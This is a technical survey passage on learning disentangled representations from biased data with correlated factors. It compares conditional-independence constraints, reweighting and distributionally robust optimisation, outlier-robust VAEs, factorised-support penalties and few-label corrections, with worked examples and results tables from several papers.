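*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) shows that even labels for every factor don't solve the problem if the latent variables still have to be independent. Suppose one latent variable determines height and another determines foot length. If height and foot length share information, the two latent variables must share at least as much. Forcing them to be independent therefore removes information about at least one of the factors.

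One linear example has two factors whose correlation is 0.8 in training. Each observed number is one factor plus noise, and the published results correspond to noise with a tenth of the factor's variance. A linear model estimates both factors, and the table shows the percentage of their variance that it explains.

| Training objective | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
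| Labels only | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Labels, with independent latent variables | 69.8 | 65.0 |
| Labels, with conditionally independent latent variables | 90.9 | 90.9 |

With labels alone, the model estimates the first factor as 0.81 times its own observation plus 0.14 times the other one. The second observation helps cancel the noise in the first while the correlation holds, but adds error once the correlation is gone. Requiring the estimates to be independent makes this worse. The estimate becomes 1.07 times the factor's own observation minus 0.46 times the other, because the model must remove everything the two estimates share, including the part that truly belongs to both factors.

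Conditional independence is a weaker requirement. Among people of the same height, the latent variable for height should not help predict the latent variable for foot length, and likewise among people with the same foot length. Across the whole population, the two latent variables can be as correlated as height and foot length are. In the linear example, imposing this requirement recovers the true factors up to noise, and the model performs equally well at both correlations, though it loses one percentage point on data like the training set.

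Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, reach a similar conclusion from the definition of disentanglement. If a latent variable encodes a fruit's shape and its value corresponds to a banana, the fruit is probably yellow, so the variable carries information about colour even though colour has no influence on it. They therefore require only that the variable carry no further information about the other factors once the shape is known. By this definition, correctly separated latent variables can be correlated, but a VAE with a factorised prior penalises that correlation. When images have correlated factors, a score based on predictions can also mistake a latent variable that is only correlated with a second factor for one that mixes the two. Träuble and colleagues had better evidence of mixing, because they changed one latent variable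 and saw both factors change.

To apply the idea to images, Funke and colleagues group the training examples by the value of one attribute and shuffle the other attributes' latent variables within each group. A second network learns to tell shuffled combinations from real ones, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. In one experiment, they selected faces from CelebA so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. The classifier trained with labels alone misclassified 49% of the rare unsmiling men, while the conditional version misclassified 25%. The method helped most at medium and high correlations and did no harm at low ones.

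These experiments did not use VAEs, because the ELBO encourages all latent variables to be independent, which would have worked against the method. The method needs discrete-valued attributes and labels for at least some examples, and someone must decide which correlations to disregard.

Even conditional independence can remove too much information if the labels are coarse. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, consider motion data labelled by activity and user. "Walking" includes both strolls and brisk walks, and one user hardly ever walks briskly. Pace therefore depends on the user even among examples of walking, so making the latent variables independent within that group removes information about pace or the user. If the model no longer represents pace, it may confuse brisk walks with running because the two are similar.

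Hu and Chen find such subgroups by clustering, and impose independence within each cluster instead of within each label. If a cluster still mixes strolls with brisk walks, the representation loses the difference between them, and the next round of clustering gets worse. To prevent this, they learn weights that compensate for the remaining correlation and use those weights to decide where to split clusters. Their method was 7.8% more accurate than the best alternative, on average over seven datasets. It needed labels for activities and users, but not for the subgroups.

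### Can a later predictor unmix the factors?

Entangled latent variables may not matter if whoever uses them can separate the factors again, as in the earlier example of recovering height from a sum and a difference. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that if one representation is an invertible linear mixture of another, an unregularised linear predictor fitted by maximum likelihood makes the same predictions from both.

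Disentanglement can still help when labelled examples are scarce. Suppose there are 100 factors and a task depends on five. With disentangled latent variables, a linear predictor needs only five non-zero weights, but with mixed ones it may need all 100. A penalty that pushes most weights to zero therefore suits the disentangled representation and can prevent overfitting. In a simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, combining the two worked best when only 5% of the factors mattered and examples were very few. The advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew.

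Research on harder tasks first seemed to favour disentanglement. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019) tested 360 models on puzzles in which a network must complete a grid of images that follows a hidden rule. The networks learned from fewer examples when the representation was more disentangled. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable gain of this kind in a simpler test, where classifiers had to recover the factors themselves.

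Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) repeated the puzzle experiment in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, using 360 VAEs and 360 models trained with BYOL, which does not encourage disentanglement. They trained ten reasoning networks on each model. The best BYOL models did slightly better than the best VAEs. A representation's informativeness, measured by how well a linear head could read the factors from it, predicted success better than its disentanglement did. Among equally informative representations, disentanglement brought little extra benefit. Nai and colleagues conclude that the earlier study credited disentanglement with a benefit that came from informativeness, since the two tend to occur together.

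Träuble and colleagues' results also partly support the objection. They could largely separate a mixed pair of factors with a few labels, and some of their entangled models reconstructed combinations that were practically absent from training. But a predictor doesn't help someone who wants to change one factor without changing the others, or to remove a protected attribute by deleting its latent variable. That person first has to find the right way to unmix the factors, which requires some knowledge of what the factors are.

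The representation also has to retain the information, and correlation makes this less likely. Suppose that height and foot length change an image in perpendicular directions and by equal amounts. In a linear VAE, the threshold from the previous section applies separately to their sum and their difference. At a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a tenth of the variance it would have if the factors were independent, so the largest β that preserves it is ten times smaller. If β is above that limit, the representation retains only overall size. A predictor could still explain 95% of the variance in height on data like the training set, but at most 50% on uncorrelated data.

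Finally, the predictor, like the linear heads discussed earlier, may learn from labelled examples that have the same bias. In the example by Funke and colleagues, each observation corresponded to a single factor, so the input was disentangled apart from the noise. The predictor trained on labels alone still combined the observations, and it lost 4.3 points when the correlation disappeared. Lachapelle and colleagues' result implies that it would have lost exactly as much with mixed inputs. The same kind of predictor fitted to uncorrelated examples would explain 90.9% of the variance at either correlation, even with no constraint on the latent variables.

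## The view that the data should be reweighted

Uncorrelated examples would have fixed the predictor in that last case, but people who don't know how their data is biased rarely have any. They could instead keep the biased examples and change how much each one counts. On this view, the problem is that training maximises an average in which each input counts in proportion to its selection weight. That weight is unknown, so reweighting methods need a substitute, such as how rare an input looks in the model's latent space or how badly the model fits it.

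### Sampling rare faces more often

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure*, Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2019) used rarity in latent space to train a face detector. Their network is a VAE whose encoder has one extra output, the probability that the image shows a face. The network learns that output from labels and the latent variables from reconstructing the faces.

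Before each pass through the training data, the encoder processes every face, and the program makes a histogram Q̂_i of the values of each latent variable z_i. It then draws faces for training with probability

W(x) ∝ ∏ 1 / ( Q̂_i(z_i(x)) + α )

A face with unusual latent values falls into bins that hold few faces, so it is drawn more often. A smaller constant α makes this correction stronger. Suppose a single latent variable sorts 1,000 rivers into 900 that bend right and 100 that bend left. The rivers that bend left then make up 16% of the draws at α = 1, 36% at α = 0.1 and nearly 50% as α approaches zero.

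Amini and colleagues trained the detectors on 200,000 celebrity faces from CelebA and 200,000 images without faces. They tested them on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from African and European countries, a benchmark balanced by skin tone and sex. The table gives the mean accuracy over four groups (darker and lighter men and women) and the standard deviation between the groups. Amini and colleagues measure bias by the variance, which is the square of this standard deviation.

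| Resampling | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 5.4 |
| α = 0.1 | 95.8 | 5.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 96.5 | 4.3 |
| α = 0.01 | 97.1 | 3.1 |
| α = 0.001 | 97.4 | 3.1 |

Accuracy on darker-skinned men rose significantly as the resampling got stronger, while accuracy on lighter-skinned men, the highest of any group, barely changed. Accuracy on darker-skinned men always remained lower, which Amini and colleagues attribute to the small number of darker-skinned male faces in the training data.

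The detector without resampling also had no decoder or latent variables, so the first improvement in the table may come partly from the added reconstruction task. The other four rows use the same network, and most of the improvement occurs among them, which suggests that resampling helps. But every photograph in the benchmark shows a face, so a detector that reported faces more readily would also score higher. The experiment also tests a classifier trained with labels, and doesn't measure whether resampling made the latent variables more informative.

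The method gives more weight to anything unusual. The ten faces with the highest sampling probabilities had features such as hats, glasses, tilted heads and shadows, as well as darker skin. It can also miss a rare combination of common values, because it treats each latent variable separately. Suppose half of all figures are squares and half are circles, and half are red and half are blue, but only 1% are red squares. The histograms for shape and color are both flat, so red squares are sampled no more often than before. If two latent variables both record which way a river bends, rare left bends are upweighted twice and can make up 90% of the draws.

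The method also depends on what the VAE has already learned. A collapsed latent variable has the same encoding for every input, so its histogram can't show which inputs are rare. If the VAE has dropped a factor because it varied too little in the training data, resampling by latent density can't find the rare values of that factor.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses the model's loss instead of a histogram. It replaces the average over the training distribution with the worst average over a set 𝒬 of distributions near it:

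minimise over θ: max over q in 𝒬 of E_q[ ℓ_θ(x) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ_θ(x) for its loss on x. A common choice for 𝒬 is all distributions within a certain KL divergence of the training distribution. In practice, one can drop the fixed limit and subtract a penalty for moving away from the training data. With a weight r_i on each of the N training points and an average weight of 1, the inner problem is then

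maximise (1/N) Σ ( r_i ℓ_i − λ r_i ln r_i )

Setting the derivative with respect to r_i to zero gives ℓ_i − λ(ln r_i + 1) − γ = 0, where the constant γ keeps the average weight at 1. So ln r_i equals ℓ_i/λ plus a constant, and the weights are

r_i = N e^(ℓ_i/λ) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j/λ)

The number λ is called the temperature. At a very high temperature all points count equally, and at a very low one only the worst-fitted points count.

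Suppose 90% of the points have a loss of 1 and 10% have a loss of 3. At λ = 1, each point in the smaller group gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a point in the larger one, so the smaller group's share of the total weight rises from 10% to about 45%.

This approach has theoretical support. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives bounds on the error after a shift that are more favourable for DRO than for ordinary training. The paper also shows that greater robustness has a drawback, because it regularises the model more strongly.

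However, a high loss doesn't always mean a point belongs to a neglected group. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong show this in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts* by fitting a line through the origin to two groups of points. The majority, 85% of the data, is very noisy, while the minority has no noise and needs a different slope. An ordinary fit follows the majority and has an average error of 1 on the minority, compared with about 0.8 on the majority. Plain DRO doesn't solve the problem, because the points with the largest errors tend to be noisy members of the majority.

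Duchi and colleagues instead look for the worst case using the expected loss at each input. This averages out random noise but keeps the loss caused by a consistently bad fit. Because most inputs occur only once in the data, the researchers approximate this by allowing only weights that vary smoothly with the input. Their method aims to protect every subpopulation above a minimum size without knowing who belongs to it, though someone has to choose that size.

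VAEs have a similar problem. Photographs of gravel are hard to reconstruct pixel by pixel, even if they are common in the training data, so plain DRO might give them a high weight for no good reason.

### An agent that biases its own data

In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) trained a VAE with DRO, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. They aren't surprised, since people normally want a VAE to model its training distribution as faithfully as possible. Their data come from an agent that learns to reach places in a maze from images alone, and the agent's own behaviour causes the bias.

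They build on an earlier method called RIG, which trains a VAE on images of the places the agent has visited. RIG samples a latent value from the prior as the next goal, the agent tries to reach it, and RIG adds the images from the attempt to the training data. Places the agent rarely visits have little influence on the VAE, so RIG seldom samples them as goals and the agent still rarely visits them.

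Castanet and colleagues' method, DRAG, adds a second network that assigns the weights. After the agent has collected new images, this network learns to give more weight to images that the VAE considers improbable, subject to the penalty with temperature λ. The VAE then trains on the weighted objective

average of r(x) × ELBO(x)

so the weights apply to both the reconstruction and the divergence from the prior. Finally, the agent improves its behaviour using the new encodings, and the cycle starts again.

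DRAG uses a network because the exponential formula can change the weights abruptly after a small change in the model. The weighting network's learning rate is 500 times smaller than the VAE's, so the weights it assigns change slowly. The network also tends to give similar images similar weights, much like the smooth weights of Duchi and colleagues.

The comparison included RIG and another earlier method, Skew-Fit, which weights each image by p(x)^(−1/λ), where p(x) is the probability the VAE assigns to it. Castanet and colleagues prove that this is the exponential formula with −ln p(x) as the loss, so Skew-Fit is a form of DRO that calculates each image's weight separately.

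Castanet and colleagues tested DRAG, RIG and Skew-Fit in four mazes and on a robot arm that starts out boxed in by four walls. They ran each method for 4 million steps with each of six random seeds. With DRAG, the agent could reach about 80% of evenly spread test goals on average. With RIG, it got stuck in part of the environment, and the average stayed below 60% even with the best of four other rules for choosing goals. Skew-Fit often got past the point where RIG got stuck, but its results were unstable. More accurate estimates of p(x) didn't help Skew-Fit or DRAG, so they attribute DRAG's stability to its smoother weights.

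These scores depend on the agent as well as the VAE, but Castanet and colleagues also examined the latent space. In one maze, RIG's VAE did not meaningfully represent anything beyond the first U-turn, while DRAG's represented nearly every area. The right temperature, λ, is less clear. The published settings give λ = 0.01, but DRAG did best with λ between 10 and 100 in the experiment that varied it.

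The maze suits DRO unusually well. Every image shows a real place, so an improbable image is never an error that the VAE should ignore. The researchers also know that they want even coverage of the whole maze. A fixed archive of photographs may contain errors, and researchers may not know what coverage they want from it.

### Shifts in an unknown attribute

A face recognition system has to distinguish people who were not in its training data. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2024), in *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, study what happens when the new people differ from the training set in an attribute that nobody identified beforehand. They point out that the usual reweighting is impossible because nobody knows which examples need more weight.

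Their solution relies on small samples varying a lot. If 10% of the people in the training set are blond, a large random sample will also be about 10% blond, but in about one random pair in 100, both people will be blond. With 68 pairs, there is about an even chance of getting at least one such pair. For each small group, Slavutsky and Benjamini calculate the AUC, the probability that two images of the same person lie closer together in the representation than images of two different people. They then train the network to minimise its usual loss plus a penalty on how much the AUC varies between groups.

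The table compares this method with ordinary training. In each case, a type that was rare in training was the most common in the test.

| Data | Rare type's share in training | AUC without shift, ordinary | AUC with shift, ordinary | AUC with shift, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces (blond hair) | 5% | 0.826 | 0.666 | 0.697 |
| Butterflies (family) | 10% | 0.869 | 0.786 | 0.838 |
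| Simulation | 5% | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.767 |
| Simulation | 10% | 0.948 | 0.808 | 0.838 |
| Simulation | 30% | 0.913 | 0.883 | 0.881 |

The method recovered more than half of the loss on butterflies but only about a fifth on faces. In the simulation, it made no difference when the rarer type was fairly common. Sampling small groups without the penalty did not help there either. Performance on unshifted data hardly changed in the simulation and rose slightly on both image datasets.

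Slavutsky and Benjamini could not use the true attribute to tune the method, because it was supposed to be unknown. Instead, they found the direction in which the data varied most and treated the top 10% of examples along it as the rare type.

The method still needs labels that show which images are of the same person. If the groups consisted of unlabelled images, the variance of their average losses would just be the variance of the individual losses divided by the group size. Penalising the variance of individual losses is a known form of DRO, according to the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024). So without labels, sampling small groups would probably add little to the methods already described.

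### Rare points as contamination

The opposite approach gives unusual points less weight. Akrami and Joshi observe that large datasets contain errors and anomalies, sometimes up to 10% of the data. An ordinary VAE is sensitive to them because the negative log-likelihood of an improbable point can be arbitrarily large.

Their robust VAE measures the fit with a quantity called the β-divergence. Its β has nothing to do with the β of a β-VAE, so the letter c will stand for it here. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, the log-likelihood in the objective becomes

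((c + 1)/c) × ( p(x|z)^c − 1 )

As c approaches zero, this turns back into ln p(x|z). For larger c, the derivative shows that each point's influence on the reconstruction is multiplied by p(x|z)^c, apart from a constant. Points that the model reconstructs badly therefore have little influence.

DRAG weights the whole ELBO, but here the divergence from the prior keeps its full weight. For a badly reconstructed point, an informative encoding adds almost nothing to the weighted reconstruction term but still incurs the full divergence penalty, so training pushes the encoding towards the prior.

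Akrami and Joshi replaced 10% of the MNIST digits with images of random noise. The ordinary VAE learned to reconstruct the noise, and this disturbed how it arranged the digits in latent space. The robust VAE, with c = 0.005, reconstructed the noise images as something like digits, and its latent space changed little. Such a small c is enough because log-likelihoods add up over hundreds of pixels. An image whose log-likelihood is 1,000 nats lower than another's gets a weight about 150 times smaller.

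A medical experiment tested whether reconstruction error could reveal artificial faults added to 10% of a set of brain scans. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.20 for the ordinary VAE and 0.85 for the robust one. The ordinary VAE had learned to reconstruct the faults, so they no longer stood out.

The value of c has to be chosen carefully, because if it is too large, the model rejects normal images as well as outliers. The real outliers are unknown in practice, so Akrami and Joshi suggest choosing c by adding fake outliers made of noise and inspecting the reconstructions by eye. On pictures of shoes mixed with other clothing, a c of 0.0007 worked best, while at 0.0009 the model produced the same output for every input.

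### The same data, opposite corrections

In the earlier example, 90% of the points have a loss of 1 and 10% have a loss of 3. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, weighting by likelihood with c = 1 multiplies each point's weight by e^(−loss), and the smaller group's share of the total weight falls from 10% to about 1.5%. DRO at temperature 1 raised it to 45%. The two formulas differ only in the sign of the exponent. The table shows this share at three strengths, where k is 1/λ in DRO and c in likelihood weighting.

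| Strength k | Upweighting, e^(k × loss) | Discounting, e^(−k × loss) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 86% | 0.2% |

The choice can determine whether a VAE encodes the difference between the groups at all. A linear VAE encodes a factor with two values only if p(1 − p)D² exceeds βs², where p is the share of the rarer value. If the weights apply to the whole objective, p(1 − p)D² is about 0.25D² when that share is 45% and 0.015D² when it is 1.5%. The model with the 45% share can therefore encode the factor at a β about 17 times as high as the model with the 1.5% share can.

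The two methods also change the weights differently during training. Under DRO, a group's extra weight shrinks as the model learns to represent the group and its loss falls. Discounting gives little weight to a group that the model fits badly, so if the model doesn't learn a genuine group early on, the weight may stay low and the model may never learn it.

Blanchet and colleagues attribute the opposite signs to when the problem arises. DRO guards against a shift that happens after training, so it looks for the model that does best under the worst nearby distribution. Robust statistics assumes that the data was corrupted before training, so it looks for the model and nearby distribution that together give the lowest loss, since that distribution may be closer to the uncorrupted one.

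We cannot tell from the data which problem we have. Suppose that 900 points in a training set look ordinary and 100 look strange. Both kinds might be equally common in the world, with the strange ones one-ninth as likely to be collected. Then the strange points should get half the total weight. Or all genuine points might look ordinary and the strange ones might come from a faulty scanner, in which case they should get none. Both explanations imply the same training distribution, so Sun and Wang's argument about selection weights applies here too.

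One of Akrami and Joshi's own experiments shows that whether an image counts as an outlier depends on what the representation is for. They mixed handwritten letters into MNIST and treated them as outliers, so they counted the robust VAE's failure to reconstruct the letters as a success. Somebody building a representation of handwriting could regard the same letters as an under-sampled part of the data. Similarly, a lesion is an outlier for someone who wants a model of healthy brains, but a doctor who wants to compare lesions needs the representation to include them.

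### Methods that try to do both

A dataset can contain some strange points that are errors and others that are genuine but under-sampled. Combining the two corrections directly doesn't work well. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, warn that DRO can amplify outliers when it uses certain measures of distance between distributions, including many in the same family as the KL divergence. They also say that a combined method should reduce to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers and to ordinary robust learning when there is no shift, and that many earlier methods fail this basic check.

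Li and colleagues treat corrupted training data and later shifts in the distribution as separate problems. They assume that an adversary has replaced a share ε of the clean training data with arbitrary points, and that the model will later face a distribution near the clean one. They measure nearness by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the models they study, protecting against such shifts amounts to penalizing the size of the model's coefficients. The remaining calculations need averages over the clean data, which they estimate with a method that a small share of outliers can't distort much.

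They prove that the resulting error in the worst-case loss is at most proportional to √ε. This bounds an average, so it guarantees little for very small groups. Ignoring constants, if 1% of the data may be false, the bound allows an average error of 0.1, which could come from an error of 10 within a genuine group that makes up 1% of the data.

The proof covers generalised linear models, which predict a label from a weighted sum of the inputs, and it requires a loss that is convex and doesn't grow too fast. A VAE with deep networks doesn't meet these conditions, so the result doesn't show that the same combination would work for a VAE.

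Smooth weights are another possible compromise. If errors are isolated but neglected groups consist of many similar points, a smooth weighting function will upweight the groups more than the errors. This seems reasonable for random noise, but it fails when the contaminating points resemble one another, as do the letters among the digits or scans with the same fault.

### What reweighting cannot restore

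Reweighting can't add inputs that were never sampled. If no training image has a square on the right side, there are no such images to give more weight to. As Blanchet and colleagues explain, DRO based on the KL divergence and related measures only redistributes weight among the observed points. Castanet and colleagues likewise require every distribution they consider to give zero probability to anything that has zero probability in the data. DRAG's agent got past this limit by visiting new places and collecting more images, which a VAE trained on a fixed dataset can't do.

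DRO with the Wasserstein distance is less restricted, because it also considers distributions whose points have moved away from the observed ones. But the result depends on how one measures the movement. If one compares images pixel by pixel, a square on the right may be further from a square on the left than from a heart on the right. A set of distributions large enough to include the missing squares would then also include many meaningless images.

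Giving rare inputs extra weight doesn't make them more varied. Suppose someone reweights 900 right bends and 100 left bends so that each kind has half the total weight. For estimating an average, a standard formula gives an effective sample size of 360 instead of 1,000. With only 10 left bends among the 1,000 rivers, it would be about 40. The VAE would train on the same 10 drawings repeatedly, and might memorise them instead of learning how rivers bend left.

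## The view that weaker assumptions or a few labels are enough

Reweighting changes how much each example counts, but a reweighted VAE still has a factorised prior, and correlated factors tend to mix under that prior. Some researchers therefore replace the assumption of independent factors with a weaker one that biased data is less likely to violate. Others add a little information about the factors, such as labels for a hundred images.

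### Assuming only that every combination is possible

Photographs of cows usually show grass and photographs of camels usually show sand, so animal and background are far from independent. But a cow on sand is only unlikely, not impossible. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues propose to assume just that much. The support of the factors is factorised if all values that occur separately can also occur together:

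support of p(z₁, …, z_k) = support of p(z₁) × … × support of p(z_k)

where × means taking every combination. Independent factors always satisfy this condition, but so can factors with a correlation of 0.9, provided that no combination has a probability of zero. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, had already reached the same condition by a causal argument. If a hidden common cause such as sex affects both height and foot length, the two are correlated, but their support still factorises as long as every combination occurs in both sexes.

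Roth and colleagues turn the condition into a penalty. For each batch of images, the program takes two latent variables, z_i and z_j, and lists every combination of a value of z_i with a value of z_j from that batch. It measures how far each combination (a, b) is from the nearest actual encoding and keeps the largest distance:

d_ij = max over (a, b) of [ min over images x of the distance from (a, b) to (z_i(x), z_j(x)) ]

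This is the Hausdorff distance between the encodings and the full set of combinations. The penalty is the sum of these distances over pairs of latent variables, multiplied by a weight γ. Roth and colleagues use pairs because 64 images give 4,096 combinations of two latent values but about 10¹⁸ combinations of ten, and no dataset could contain them all. The reconstruction term stays in the objective because without it the encoder could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every image the same encoding.

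Suppose a batch of 1,000 examples contains only the encodings (0, 0) and (1, 1). The combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) are missing, and each is at a distance of 1 from the nearest encoding, so the penalty is 1. Moving one example to each missing corner reduces the penalty to 0, even if the other 998 examples stay where they were. The total correlation, which the β-TCVAE penalises, only falls from 1 bit to 0.98.

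The penalty can also distinguish separate factors from mixed ones. If the four corners are the true values of two factors, a model that encodes their sum and difference (each divided by √2) arranges them in a diamond. The lowest sum then never occurs with the highest difference, and the penalty is 0.71 however common each corner is.

If (0, 1) and (1, 0) never occur, however, the penalty is lower for the mixed encoding. Separate latent variables for the two factors have a penalty of 1, while the sum and difference have a penalty of 0 because the difference never varies. Wang and Jordan describe a similar limit for one of their methods, which uses labels. When a relevant and an irrelevant feature coincide in every training example, the method captures neither.

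Even when every combination is present, a factorised support does not determine the factors. If the factors are Gaussian, every pair of values is possible, and this remains true after any rotation. Roth and colleagues therefore assume that each factor has a limited range. But a model could still swirl the points in the middle of a square and leave the edges in place, which would mix the factors without penalty. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) lists the Hausdorff method as having no guarantee of finding the true factors. It adds that Wang and Jordan prove a guarantee, but under a very strong assumption about how the factors produce the data, which their proposed training method does not enforce.

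Barin Pacela and colleagues rely on sharp edges in the distribution instead. If a study admits only people taller than 150 cm, the density of the data drops abruptly at that height, whatever the foot length, and a smooth, invertible encoder preserves the drop. Their method adjusts the latent variables until each edge lies at a fixed value of one variable. The theory guarantees that this recovers which side of each edge an input is on, but not the exact value of the underlying factor. The theory allows correlated factors and does not require a factorised support. On disentanglement benchmarks, the method did better than the alternatives they tested.

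In this example, the bias creates the edge. A selection rule that involved two factors at once, such as a limit on body mass index, would create a slanted edge, and a latent variable aligned with that edge would mix height and weight. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* tries to recover the factors from how they act on the data, without relying on how the factors are distributed.

### How much the penalty helps

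Roth and colleagues tested the penalty on Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D, using the same correlation formula as Träuble and colleagues. They correlated one, two or three pairs of factors at σ = 0.1, a stronger correlation than any in the earlier study. In another condition, one factor was a shared confounder, correlated with all the others at σ = 0.2. They measured disentanglement on uncorrelated test images with the DCI score, which is 100 if each latent variable helps predict only one factor. The table gives median scores for β-VAEs, first without the penalty and then with it.

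| Correlated in training | Shapes3D | dSprites | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.7 → 91.2 | 32.2 → 49.9 | 25.6 → 32.8 |
| One pair | 71.6 → 80.9 | 9.5 → 19.7 | 20.5 → 28.4 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 → 67.6 | 7.5 → 17.3 | 23.6 → 28.0 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 → 47.9 | (too few factors) | 11.6 → 14.3 |
| Shared confounder | 38.0 → 63.5 | 11.4 → 15.8 | 11.8 → 16.1 |

The penalty raised the score in every setting, but the models still scored lower when the data was correlated. On Shapes3D, a shared confounder lowered the β-VAE's score from 70.7 to 38.0 without the penalty and from 91.2 to 63.5 with it. The penalty reduced the drop only from 33 points to 28, so most of its improvement on the confounded data also appears on unbiased data. On the other two datasets, even the improved scores are low.

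The penalty's benefit for later predictions depended more on the bias. When Roth and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the factors from the representation, the penalty helped little if the training and test correlations were similar, but helped more if they were very different.

The improvement at σ = 0.1 is surprising because the penalty's assumption hardly holds there. A pair of opposite extreme values is e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as a pair of matching ones, so in practice the training images will never include opposite extremes. However, the DCI score averages over all factors. Only one pair of the six factors in Shapes3D was correlated, and the penalty may have improved the separation of the other 14 pairs. Träuble and colleagues found that such averages can hide the entanglement of a correlated pair. Roth and colleagues show images from their best runs in which the penalty separated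 factors that the β-VAE had mixed, but the scores in the table don't measure the correlated pair separately.

Batch size is another limit. The experiments used batches of 64 images, and a combination found in 1 of every 1,000 images appears in only about 6% of these batches (1 − 0.999⁶⁴). In the other 94%, the penalty treats the combination as missing and may push the encoder towards mixing the factors. A batch of 1,000 images would contain it 63% of the time, but would need about 3,800 times as many distance calculations, because the program compares every combination with every encoding.

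Contamination is also a problem, because the penalty depends on the largest gap and one stray image can open or close a gap. Roth and colleagues tried averaging the gaps to make the penalty less sensitive to outliers, but in a test with one correlated pair this reduced the disentanglement score from 55.9 to 33.5.

These experiments also provide evidence against raising β. A higher β, which pushes the encodings harder towards independence, brought them closer to a factorised support but made disentanglement worse. Roth and colleagues attribute this to the false assumption that the factors are independent. Posterior collapse could contribute, because the Hausdorff distance also shrinks when the latent means all approach zero. On MPI3D, the penalty gave its best results without the prior (β = 0), but on Shapes3D it worked better with the prior.

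The scores in the table come from the best weights for each setting, and finding those weights requires test images with known factors. When such images aren't available, Roth and colleagues suggest using the Hausdorff distance on the training data to guide the choice of weights. The distance was related to disentanglement at every correlation they tried, though less closely when the correlation was strong. But a lower distance doesn't always mean better disentanglement. In the results for β, the distance fell while disentanglement got worse.

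### Recombining latent values

Jung and colleagues' method of exchanging latent variables between images also assumes a factorised support, but applies the assumption to the decoded images instead of to distances between encodings. They measure how realistic those images are with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, which they first train on the same dataset.

Jung and colleagues tested their method on Shapes3D with correlated factors at σ = 0.1. On the same 100-point scale, its DCI score was 83.7 without correlation, 79.8 with one correlated pair, 80.6 with two and 80.1 with three. The β-VAE with the Hausdorff penalty scored 47.9 with three pairs. The two methods aren't directly comparable, because Jung and colleagues use a more powerful decoder and represent each latent variable as a list of numbers. Still, three correlated pairs lowered their method's score by only about 4 points,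 compared with 43 for the β-VAE. The evidence comes from only one dataset, with three random seeds per correlated setting, and the scores are again averages over all factors.

Measuring realism with a model trained on biased data could reinforce the bias. If the data contains no tall people with small feet, an image of one may be rated improbable, and training would then push the image towards a more common combination. Requiring the encoder to recover the exchanged values counteracts this. In a test without correlated factors, this recovery term also improved disentanglement more than the realism term did. The DCI score was 17.5 with reconstruction alone, 22.4 with the realism term added, 59.7 with the recovery term added and 88.7 with both.

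Someone also has to choose the rule for exchanging latent variables. An attribute such as wall colour can only replace the wall colour of another image, whereas objects in a scene can take one another's places. Using the rule for objects on Shapes3D lowered the score from 88.7 to 12.7. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the kinds of factor are known in advance, and that their method has no theoretical guarantee.

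### A hundred labels, or pairs of images

Researchers can also tackle correlation after training. Träuble and colleagues started with VAEs that had mixed two correlated factors, and labelled those factors for a small number of images. They used decision trees to find the two latent variables that best predicted the factors. Then they fitted a linear regression from these latent variables to the factors and replaced the latent variables with the regression's predictions.

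On Shapes3D at σ = 0.2, 100 labelled images reduced the pair's entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. At σ = 0.4, they reduced it from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 of the other pairs. A hundred labelled images can be enough because the regression only has to learn to undo a mixture of two numbers. More labels helped little, and with 10,000 the score at σ = 0.2 was still 0.15.

The repair fails unless two latent variables contain the correlated factors separately from everything else. It also fails for factors with no natural order, such as colour, because linear regression needs meaningful numerical values. Replacing the regression with a small neural network can help in these cases. Neither method can restore a factor that the VAE has dropped.

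If the labelled images have the same bias as the training data, they also provide less information than the same number of unbiased images would. In the example where height and foot length have a correlation of 0.9, their difference varies 4.4 times less than their sum. The regression's weight for the difference is therefore 4.4 times as uncertain as its weight for the sum, and predictions for a tall person with small feet depend heavily on the difference.

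Träuble and colleagues also tried to prevent the mixing during training, using a method called Ada-GVAE. It trains on pairs of images that differ in one factor, without labels identifying that factor. The method encodes both images and compares their encodings of each latent variable. It treats the variables that differ most as changed and the rest as shared, and replaces the two encodings of each shared variable with their average. The decoder then has to reconstruct both images.

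This penalizes latent variables that mix factors. If one latent variable holds the sum of height and foot length and another holds the difference, a change in height alters both. Whenever the averaging removes one of these changes, the reconstruction gets worse. A latent variable that contains only height avoids the problem.

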